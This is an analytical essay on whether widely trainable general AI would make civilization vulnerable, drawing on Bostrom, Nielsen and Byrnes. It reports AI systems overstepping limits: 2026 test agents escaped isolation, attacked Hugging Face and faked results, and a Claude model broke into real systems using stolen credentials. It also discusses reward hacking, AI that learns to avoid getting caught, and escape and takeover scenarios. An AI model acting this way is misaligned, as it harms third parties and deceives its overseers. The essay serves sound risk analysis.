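Unlike a nuclear bomb, a general AI isn't designed to destroy things, and most owners would presumably use theirs to write software or run a business. So even if Byrnes is right about the hardware, comparing general AI to easy nukes requires explaining how owning one leads to devastation. This could happen in three ways: the AI could help its owner find or build a destructive technology, the owner could use it to seize power, or it could escape control and do the harm itself.

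Better methods of making an AI obey its owner would make it less likely to escape, but they would also make it a more reliable tool for an owner who wants to develop a weapon or seize power. An AI could be trained to refuse harmful requests from everyone, including its owner, but people who train their own can skip that training.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than about 90 per cent of it. He equates the existence of such a recipe with the VWH, but the VWH is broader, since Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far lower and his hypothesis also covers technologies that only states can afford. Nielsen lists easy-to-make nuclear weapons as a candidate, though he says they would not directly threaten human existence on their own.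 He worries that in a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors, a small attack could escalate into a war between the major powers.

Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. Nielsen's other candidates include an engineered pandemic and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize them. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life publicly abandoned that work and published a warning in *Science*.

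AI could speed up science and technology in general. Nielsen thinks a superintelligence might quickly find recipes that people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find. On this view, AI is dangerous mainly because it leads to other inventions. In terms of Bostrom's urn, many more people would be drawing balls, and much faster.

AI could also make up for a lack of skill. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s it had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with expertise in science and technology, and it ran programs to develop chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than its leaders had hoped. Most groups with such aims are less competent than Aum, and Nielsen fears that AI will greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic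 competence".

Widely held general AI could cause devastation only if a sufficiently destructive technology exists and the AI either discovers it or makes a known one much easier to use. The AI's owner must then be able to build and use it before anyone stops them. A general AI mostly helps with the knowledge, which is enough in Bostrom's story because everybody already has glass and batteries. Building a real nuclear weapon takes more than knowledge. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published this, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. An AI that offered a better design would not change that unless it also found an easier way to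 get the material.

Nielsen gets around this by assuming many superintelligences that can also act in the physical world. If people can make one such mind, he says, they can make a million and run each a thousand times faster. But Byrnes estimates that running one system at human speed takes one gaming card, so Nielsen's million would need the computing power of a billion cards. Someone with modest hardware would have between one and perhaps a few thousand tireless researchers, each as able as von Neumann if Byrnes is right. That is far more scientific talent than Aum had, and it might be enough to find something terrible, but it is much less than Nielsen assumes.

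### Power in anybody's hands

Nielsen mainly argues that superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it confers, whether people or rogue machines wield that power. He thinks the focus on rogue AI has had two bad effects. One is that people who doubt machines could escape control dismiss the whole risk. The other is that people who take the possibility seriously work on making AI obey, which he believes makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behavior. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped start a race to build stronger systems.

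Nielsen also regards good behavior in AI as unstable. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a simple aim, and a system's success can be checked against reality. But restricting what a system will reveal requires people to agree on which truths are too dangerous, and armies, open-source programmers and idealists will all disagree. The restrictions are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that fine-tuning an existing open model for a few hundred dollars made it far more helpful with dangerous biology.

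A carefully trained AI might recognize dangerous lines of research and decline to pursue them. People have sometimes recognized such dangers early. Szilard thought of the chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists warned about mirror life before anyone had made it. But a rule in one AI doesn't prevent somebody else from training another without it, and if training is cheap, anyone can do so.

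Companies that run AI on their own servers can see how people use it and stop some of those who try to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations fell into seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Nobody is watching an AI that runs in its owner's house, so Nielsen's argument is stronger for home-trained AI than for the systems most people use now.

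He goes too far, though, when he says that whether AI escapes control is not fundamental to averting the risk. Governments could try to keep a superintelligence in the hands of responsible owners, but that would help only if those owners could control it. If nobody can, the only safe policy is for nobody to build one.

### Friendly or vulnerable

The value of faster discovery depends on what there is to discover. Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, the rival to the VWH, holds that people will almost certainly never find anything that dooms civilization. Nielsen deliberately did not define it as the exact opposite of the VWH, which leaves room for positions between the two. Someone who believes in a friendly world can support banning harmful products such as asbestos or leaded gasoline while leaving basic research alone. They can also welcome a general AI in every home, since they would expect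 it, on balance, to produce cures, useful inventions, and remedies for any problems it caused.

History gives this view some support. Nielsen imagines telling people in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. They would probably have expected widespread ruin, but their descendants developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. People have also dealt with thousands of technologies by fixing problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects the same approach to work well with AI in the short term, but he doubts that institutions can improve fast enough if AI compresses centuries of discovery into a few years.

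It is hard to say what evidence would decide between the two hypotheses. One ungovernable recipe for ruin would refute the friendly one, but failing to find a recipe, however long people searched, would not prove it. Searching deliberately is also very dangerous, because a successful search would produce the recipe. Nielsen, a scientist, admits that he finds the puzzle seductive but says people should resist it.

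Physics alone cannot settle the question either. Nielsen describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there and would seem impossible until chemists understood enough to start one, which could then spread across the sands and consume everything in its path. Chemists on Earth know the same laws of nature but face no such danger.

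The most useful evidence is therefore indirect. The world looks more vulnerable if the skill and money needed to misuse known dangerous technologies keep falling faster than the cost of protection, and less so if protection keeps up. An unknown technology could still break the pattern. Whether the world is vulnerable remains an open question, and people would find out sooner if anyone could train a general AI than if only a few could.

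### Seizing power

Nielsen argues that it is not enough to monitor the few people who want to destroy civilization, because many people want power over others. He points out that colonial powers destroyed or oppressed indigenous populations, often out of indifference rather than malice, because those people were in the way.

An owner who wanted to seize power with a general AI would need a system that obeys, some way to turn its intelligence into money, weapons or political control, and a lead over everyone else. The lead would be the hardest of these to get if the technology were widely held. Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast copies of von Neumann could permanently prevent anyone from building another. Someone who found the method first and quickly acquired a lot of hardware might achieve this, but one of tens of thousands of owners with the same algorithm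 and similar graphics cards would have no such advantage. Nielsen likewise expects that unless one organization rises to "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own systems and come into conflict.

Even a successful seizure of power would count as devastation in Bostrom's sense only if the takeover, or the wars between rivals trying to prevent it, killed 15 per cent of humanity or halved the world economy. A permanent dictatorship could be dreadful without doing either. Seizing power is therefore the least convincing of the three routes from cheap training to devastation, though it is a serious worry where only a few organizations have the most powerful AI.

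### Why a home-trained AI might not obey

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the companion to his essay on graphics cards, Byrnes argues that the brain-like AI he expects would be ruthless and deceptive by default. He agrees that the language models of the time were mostly as nice as they seemed, so his argument depends on differences in how the two kinds of AI learn.

A language model first learns to predict human writing, then produces the kind of text it has learned to predict. In Byrnes's made-up example, a model must produce a difficult mathematical proof. Its chance of success is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 1 in 1,000 after learning to imitate human text, and 30 per cent after all the later training. Imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement. The later training mostly changes which human-like behaviors are more common. Kindness in human writing does not usually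 hide a plan to betray someone, so a language model's kindness usually doesn't either.

Brain-like AI would learn by reinforcement rather than by imitating people in this way. It would try things, receive a numerical reward and learn to make plans that bring more reward. Byrnes gives the example of a man, Ahmed, standing in line for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that standing there gets you ice cream, and will join the line only if they want some. Most people also feel some pull to fit in, or feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad. Byrnes thinks these reactions come from innate drives, which a programmer would have to write into the AI's reward function, the code that calculates the reward. Without them, the AI would learn a great deal about people but care about them no more than about any other complicated object.

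Nobody knows how to write that code. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have often earned reward in ways their makers did not intend. One learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. If people punished the AI whenever they noticed bad behavior, it could learn either to behave well or to avoid getting caught, and Byrnes expects the latter. The AI would also keep learning as it worked, so even if its intentions were good at first, they might change. Byrnes doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise it by checking a sample of its decisions, because the supervisor would lack what the stronger AI had learned on the job.

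Byrnes concludes that unless somebody invents better methods first, people can be almost certain that such an AI is pretending if it seems nice. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's broader version of this view. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, whatever its design.

Other researchers are more hopeful, partly because of their experience with language models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which began as an internal document at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values that one of them, Claude 3 Opus, would hold on ideal reflection and those of a typical person, he would probably pick Claude's. But he is very worried about future models. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned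 models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani is about 90 per cent sure that current AIs do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that early superintelligences will too. He also thinks that the remaining rare failures could carry a more than 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who discussed this with him, disagreed with that last step.

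Most of this is compatible with Byrnes's view, since he never claimed that the language models of 2025 were secretly plotting. The disagreement is over how much of their good behavior would carry over to a different kind of AI. In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt argues that methods such as training on human feedback, examining a model's internal workings and restricting what it can do would transfer. Greenblatt also expects people to combine a new kind of system with language models, in which case it might keep some of their human-like habits, though Byrnes would expect heavy reinforcement learning to wear these away. Good behavior in current models is therefore direct evidence about an AI made by altering downloaded weights, but only weak evidence about one trained from scratch with an undiscovered algorithm.

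Byrnes sees some hope because programmers would choose the reward function directly, and he suspects that human compassion depends on the equivalent of only dozens to hundreds of lines of code. But even if somebody finds those lines, everyone who trains an AI must use them correctly. Byrnes expects that some group will eventually build a misaligned system anyway.

### What an escaped AI would need

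An escaped AI would have to survive, acquire resources and overcome whoever tried to stop it. Low hardware requirements would help it survive. A system small enough to run on one gaming graphics card could hide on any gaming PC it broke into, whereas a leading language model needs a server. To kill more than a billion people, it would still need a destructive technology or control of a great many machines.

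AI systems might cause mass destruction by controlling machines, without any new weapon. If they ran most of the world's infrastructure and large numbers of robots, they could act together to cut people off from food, water and power. Whether this supports the VWH depends on the version of the hypothesis. Such a takeover would require an enormous stock of machines that other people had already built and connected, so it does not fit Nielsen's version, in which a recipe for ruin has to be cheap and easy. It can fit Bostrom's, which sets no limit on what the dangerous capabilities cost, although it is very different from easy nukes. It also has less to do with cheap training, because the systems running power grids and factories would probably come from large companies.

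### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, more evidence emerged of what AI systems do when they get past the limits people set for them. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI.

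The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognized that this was outside their task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them.

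In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did experiment with falsifying records of their own actions, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked results, all of them small, easily noticed tests. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

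In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

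Anthropic calls these failures biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had coordinated, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. Its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

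Byrnes predicted some of this in 2025, when he wrote that training models to succeed at tasks by any means would make them lie and cheat more. The models in these incidents were doggedly pursuing a score or a hidden piece of data at other people's expense, but none of them tried to gain power for its own sake, as his ruthless schemer would. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning did not increase during its reinforcement training, and that additional alignment training reduced it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) takes a position between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who it says have largely seen a crisis of alignment. Some middle position seems right. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, but a well-aligned model would have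 behaved safely even with internet access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

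The limits on capability may not last long. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to seize control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

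### What the incidents say about small developers

All these systems came from well-funded companies with full-time safety staff. If such companies cannot reliably prevent this behavior, a small firm that trains an AI of similar ability probably can't either. A single agent can also behave this way. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of Claude working alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

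Small developers would also lack much of what Anthropic cites in arguing that its risk is low: experience with earlier models, attempts to detect hidden misalignment, and monitoring and restrictions on how its staff use the models. A small group training its first general AI would have no earlier models to learn from and might not monitor it at all. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, and after finding it the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for more. A hobbyist whose AI broke into a stranger's computer might never find out, so the lack of similar reports from small developers is not very reassuring.

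The incidents cannot show how often a small developer's AI would misbehave, because the companies had told their models to attack computer systems and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent this. Most small developers would never set up such a test. The incidents involved language models, so they provide little evidence about the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. They also don't show what people would deliberately do with such systems. The damage was illegal and expensive, but far short of devastation.

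If METR is right that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capability, the weaker models that small developers have now are presumably low-risk for the same reason. That reason would no longer apply once small developers could train a general AI.

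## Which kind of vulnerability it would be

Bostrom's types of vulnerability differ mainly in who does the damage and why, which largely determines what could prevent it. A general AI that anyone could train might not fit Type-1, although it resembles easy nukes, his model for that type. The apocalyptic residual causes a Type-1 disaster deliberately, whereas the people who caused a disaster with general AI might not have wanted one.

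### Easy enough and destructive enough

Bostrom gives three cases to show how a weapon's destructiveness trades off against how easy it is to make. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. In a scenario he calls "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks the world might not quite count as vulnerable in this case. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would become a much greater threat, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people also need a year, but they make a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years, since only one group would have to succeed.

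If Byrnes is right about the hardware, training a general AI would take no more effort than these moderate cases. Even the people who develop the method might not need long. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years, or six years for a team of five.

It is much less clear how much damage one use could do. Bostrom's threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths. If all 8,000 or so people in his apocalyptic residual had a general AI and used it to kill, each would have to kill about 150,000 people to reach it. If only 100 of them had one, each would have to kill 12 million. A single owner would need something like the bio-doom agent.

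An AI that enabled five people to make such an agent would create a Type-1 vulnerability, though the agent would be the black ball and the AI the means of finding it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the general worry that AI dramatically increases the number of potential bad actors by spreading expert knowledge. More precisely, AI increases the number of people able to do great harm, though the number who want to may stay the same.

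### What almost everyone wants

In Bostrom's story, most people leave the bomb alone because hardly anyone gains from blowing up a city. But a capable AI would be useful to almost anyone, so most people who could get one probably would.

This makes little difference if the main danger is people using AI to develop weapons, because ordinary owners would still be harmless. But if the main danger is misalignment, which Byrnes expects by default, it matters a great deal, because everyone who trains a powerful AI then adds to the danger, whatever they intend. That case is closer to a version of easy nukes in which the device made of glass, metal and a battery was also the cheapest way to heat a house, and every so often one exploded because someone had been careless or had made an honest mistake about safety.

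Byrnes thinks this describes the researchers now looking for a successor to language models. He calls them "generally sincere but mistaken". They often present their work as a contribution to safety, using words like "controllability" and "robustness", and he expects them to convince their friends, colleagues and regulators as they have convinced themselves. This is one critic's view of his opponents, but it doesn't assume they have bad intentions.

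Experience with existing AI also suggests that malice is only part of the problem. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, says that many of today's most pressing risks come from casual abuse, unsuitable uses and the actions of well-intentioned developers, which discussions of risk often overlook. Today's harms fall far short of devastation, though, so this is weak evidence about what would cause a disaster with general AI.

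### Accident, rivalry or accumulation

In a note, Bostrom describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors. "Normally responsible actors" give a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny and wrongly decide to go ahead with it. A conscientious firm whose AI turned out to be misaligned seems to fit this description. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly argues that once society is in a vulnerable state, either misalignment or a plain malfunction could cause people to lose control of AI. It argues that at least one of these is very likely to happen eventually, though it relies partly on the precautionary principle.

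But a Type-0 risk must also be hidden, and the people involved must be willing to go ahead even if they are well coordinated. The general risk from AI is not hidden. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build AGI, opens with that statement. A particular flaw could still be hidden, as the behavior of lithium was in the Castle Bravo test. If the world's experts jointly examined a training method and agreed that it was safe, but it then caused a disaster, that would be a true Type-0 case. A disaster is harder to describe this way when thousands of developers each decide for themselves.

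Bostrom classified a race to superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, lists competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, along with dangerous capabilities, weapons and the centralization of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that racing is dangerous because it leaves developers less able to be cautious, do the necessary safety research or notice warning signs.

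Bostrom's definition of a Type-2a vulnerability requires only that the actors be powerful and have incentives to do enormous harm. He says that these actors are typically few, and people usually worry about racing among large companies and states. But if home-trained AI made its owners powerful enough, the definition could cover 50,000 people as well as five.

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, describes such a world in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. He assumes that every AI obeys its owner and that more and more people own one that can improve itself. They would all be better off if nobody attacked, but the first to attack would probably win, by telling an AI to hide, build factories and make itself smarter. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. He thinks a handful of governments could survive it for a while, as the nine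 nuclear states have so far, but he worries that the most ruthless owner would strike first while decent people hesitated. One commenter objected that if the first attack wins, an early owner could use the same advantage to stop AI from spreading. Herd accepted this but doubted that people would do so.

An owner like this need not be careless or want to end the world. Besides takeover by a misaligned AGI, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists a separate catastrophic risk that someone seeking world domination will misuse an obedient one. It counts 100 million deaths as catastrophic, which is less than a tenth of Bostrom's threshold, so a catastrophe in the paper's sense may fall short of devastation in his.

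Type-2b describes quite well how the risk could build up. Suppose each of 50,000 developers takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each could truthfully say that their own system was almost certainly safe, and each would benefit from it. Together they would cause five disasters on average, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99 per cent. In one respect, though, Type-2b looks like the worst fit, because in that type no single actor does much harm, whereas one escaped superintelligence might do all the harm.

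The search for the method may be a Type-2b problem too. Byrnes thinks progress towards brain-like AI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. No single paper is dangerous, and each one helps its author's career, but together they could explain how to build superintelligence.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort the harms differently in *TASRA* (2023), by who is accountable and what they intended. One category covers AI built by so many people that nobody is uniquely responsible. Another, "willful indifference", covers makers who foresee harm and accept it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Willful indifference is a useful addition to Bostrom's scheme because a better safety test would not stop an indifferent developer, though it would help a mistaken one.

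So if misalignment is the main danger, cheap general AI is best described as a hybrid. Access to it would spread as in Type-1, but the people who caused harm would have ordinary motives, as in Type-0 or Type-2. This combination is particularly hard to deal with. Bostrom says that caution by the pivotal actor could help with a Type-0 vulnerability, but only if incautious actors don't then rush to use the same technology. Cheap training would make that rush likely.

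The VWH can be true whichever type of vulnerability AI would be, because the hypothesis covers devastation regardless of who causes it. An AI that made devastation extremely likely through carelessness would confirm the hypothesis, even though it would not be a Type-1 case.

### Counting the people who could do it

Suppose that Byrnes's tens of thousands of capable actors number 50,000, and that one in a million of them is apocalyptic, in line with Bostrom's guess about people in general. If N actors each have an independent chance p of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is:

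1 − (1 − p)^N

In a group of 50,000 actors, there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one wants to destroy civilization. If 100 million people had a sufficiently capable AI, about 100 of them would want to do so.

Nobody has measured how many developers would be dangerously careless. One in 1,000 would be a fairly low rate for most kinds of carelessness, but it would still mean 50 dangerously careless developers among 50,000.

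| Number of actors | Expected number of apocalyptic actors (1 in a million) | Chance of at least one | Expected number of careless actors (1 in 1,000) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000005 | 0.0005% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 50 | almost 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% | 100,000 | almost 100% |

If tens of thousands of actors could train general AI, carelessness would be by far the larger problem, and the situation would be rather unlike the "easy nukes" scenario. With 100 million actors, there would also be the easy-nukes problem that a few of them might deliberately cause mass destruction.

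The 5 per cent estimate is probably too low. Bostrom's one in a million is a minimum, and people who want to cause destruction might seek out the technology. Many of the 50,000 actors would be teams. If each had ten members, the chance that at least one team included an apocalyptic member would be about 39 per cent, though that person would still have to get control of the AI. The calculation also covers only a single moment, and the risk would grow over the years. On the other hand, people this destructive may be less likely than others to acquire the necessary skills.

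The figures for carelessness need a different correction, because a careless developer would cause a disaster only if the AI were misaligned, escaped, and overcame everyone who tried to stop it. If each of the 50 careless developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing devastation, the chance that at least one did would be about 40 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats developers as independent. Most of them would probably use the same published method, and perhaps the same code, so they would tend to fail or succeed together. Suppose the standard method has a one in ten chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the developers' chances were independent, about 5,000 of the 50,000 would end up with a misaligned system. If everything depended on one shared flaw, there would be a 10 per cent chance that all 50,000 did, and otherwise none would. The average number of misaligned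 systems is the same in both cases, but with a shared flaw, failure is less likely and far worse when it happens. The actual risk would probably lie between the two, since some developers would alter the code.

The number of developers also matters less if p is very high. If nearly every brain-like AI is ruthless by default, as Byrnes believes, the first developer to train a powerful enough one could cause a catastrophe, whether there are five developers or 50,000. Having more developers would still make it harder to get everyone to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives this as a reason to worry about the spread even of systems that are not directly useful for doing harm, because they could help more people do advanced AI research. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky says that at least some of the leading people at companies like DeepMind and Anthropic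 would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He is gloomy about what happens when the technology spreads beyond them.

### When well-meaning developers disagree

Large numbers of people can cause trouble even if everyone is careful and public-spirited. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an important step alone. The members all want to do what is best for everyone, but each judges the step separately and may get it wrong. The step therefore happens if the most optimistic member approves of it, whatever the average member thinks. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

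One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had one or two dozen rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits soon multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one. In the paper's model, people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of the step is −1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. With only four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent. With 50,000 people, it is about 50 per cent even when the true value is −4.2, where each person has only about a 1 in 72,000 chance of wrongly approving the step.

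Suppose somebody publishes a new way to train a general AI, with ambiguous evidence that it is safe. Most developers might decide to wait, but their restraint would achieve little if one optimist went ahead. The people able to use the method might also be unusually optimistic, since people who thought the research was too dangerous may never have learned how to do it. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem when they discuss who should get a vote on such decisions.

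This kind of disaster doesn't fit any of the types in Bostrom's typology. It happens because people who all want the same thing fail to coordinate. Nobody in it has apocalyptic motives, as in Type-1, or is responding to a selfish incentive, as in Type-2. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which a well-coordinated group would also have gone ahead, but here a group that pooled its judgments would usually have held back.

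As remedies, the paper suggests that people share their evidence and reasoning, be more cautious when more people could act, or accept the group's decision. In one version of the model, each person should act only if they estimate the value of the step at 0.54 or more when two people could act, and at 1 or more when four could. American microbiologists took a collective approach in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

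Tens of thousands of AI developers would find it hard to do the same. They might not know who the others were, and discussing a method in enough detail to judge its safety could spread the method further. Raising one's own standard of evidence requires no discussion, but it works only if the optimists do it too.

A critic might reply that dissenters who ignored the group have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg did by leaking the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues take this seriously but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. In any case, the argument for letting dissenters act alone is weaker when a single mistake could be impossible to undo.

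### Changing what people want

Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives when the vulnerability is Type-1. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a black ball would be, so the number of people needed to devastate civilization with it might be one, ten, a hundred or many more. He treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new size and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so halving the residual removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and about 5 per cent if it spans six.

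That estimate is an average over technologies nobody has invented yet, and it is too pessimistic for a technology that few people can use. With 50,000 actors, halving the share who are apocalyptic would cut the chance of at least one from 4.9 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. With 100 million owners, it would cut the expected number from 100 to 50 but hardly change the chance of at least one. Bostrom makes a similar exception for the early years of a technology that requires special equipment, when laboratories could screen the people they hire. Screening would be much harder if people needed only a graphics card or a rented server.

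Halving carelessness would also achieve little by itself, since 25 careless developers are almost as worrying as 50. To reduce the chance of having at least one careless developer to 5 per cent, the rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Bostrom thinks that shrinking the apocalyptic residual by anything like this much would require re-engineering human nature. Carelessness may be much easier to reduce, because most careless developers do not want an AI that turns on them. If somebody found a reliable way to train a safe AI and built it into the standard software, most people would use it without having to become wiser or kinder. Developers' tendency to copy each other would then help, since one good method could protect nearly all of them.

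If, as Bostrom guesses, a gain of less than 1 per cent of income is enough to tempt half the population, the safe method would have to leave its users almost no worse off. Making people twice as altruistic would help only if the gain were between 1 and 2 per cent. So if the safe method made an AI noticeably slower or less capable, many people would probably avoid it. Even if it had no drawbacks, some would remove it out of curiosity or in the hope of an advantage, and if one in 1,000 did so, there would again be 50 dangerous developers. The most promising safe method would also produce the best AI, so that nobody had a practical reason to remove it.

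Laws and taxes could make it in developers' own interest to be careful. Nielsen argues that safety should not depend on altruism alone, because everyone shares the benefits of safety and markets therefore supply too little of it. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their systems do, including harm from the open models they release. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers making it a crime to create AI agents that pose large-scale risks to society. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent or negligence, because the crime would carry strict liability, as water pollution by chemical companies already does. The paper expects this to make developers more careful, but concedes that developers have worked on safety for more than twenty years and people can still get around their safeguards.

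Such measures suit large companies better than hobbyists, who have less money to lose and may not expect to get caught. They also rely mostly on punishment after the fact, which is of little use if civilization has been devastated. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned most responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments. The study adds that end users would generally act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. If anyone could train a general AI, many end users would also be developers.

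Bostrom also notes that changing motives could help indirectly. If many people became slightly more benevolent, society might cooperate enough to support stronger controls on dangerous technology, even if the worst individuals had not changed. Without such controls, a perfect safety method would still leave Herd's rivals with reasons to attack each other. And if 100 million people had a general AI, about 100 of them would want to destroy civilization, and their AI would reliably do what they told it.

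## Whether other AI systems could keep an uncoordinated world stable

In the easy-nukes story, owning a bomb doesn't protect anyone from other people's bombs. General AI is different because a system that can find a weakness can often help repair it. It could check software for flaws, design vaccines or watch networks for intruders. A world full of general AI might therefore stay safe without much coordination, as long as the people who want to protect it have better AI than the people who endanger it.

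Other AI systems would probably keep an uncoordinated world stable, because large companies and governments own most of the large computers, and a larger computer can run a bigger model or more copies of the same one. If one graphics card can run a scientist as capable as von Neumann, a company with 100,000 cards can run 100,000 such scientists, or perhaps a single system far more capable than any of them. Expensive general AI might also arrive years before the cheap kind, which would give its owners time to prepare. Byrnes considers both arguments in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and rejects them.

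### Which kind comes first

The length of the head start depends on how the first general AI comes about. If it takes a training run as large as Grok 4's, a small firm might have to wait from about two years to more than thirty before it could afford the same run, depending on how fast training gets cheaper. The wait would be much shorter if somebody released or stole the weights.

Large companies might have no head start on general AI. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could find a much more efficient algorithm first and get it working on the machines it already has. If that happened, large companies would soon have stronger versions, since they own more chips.

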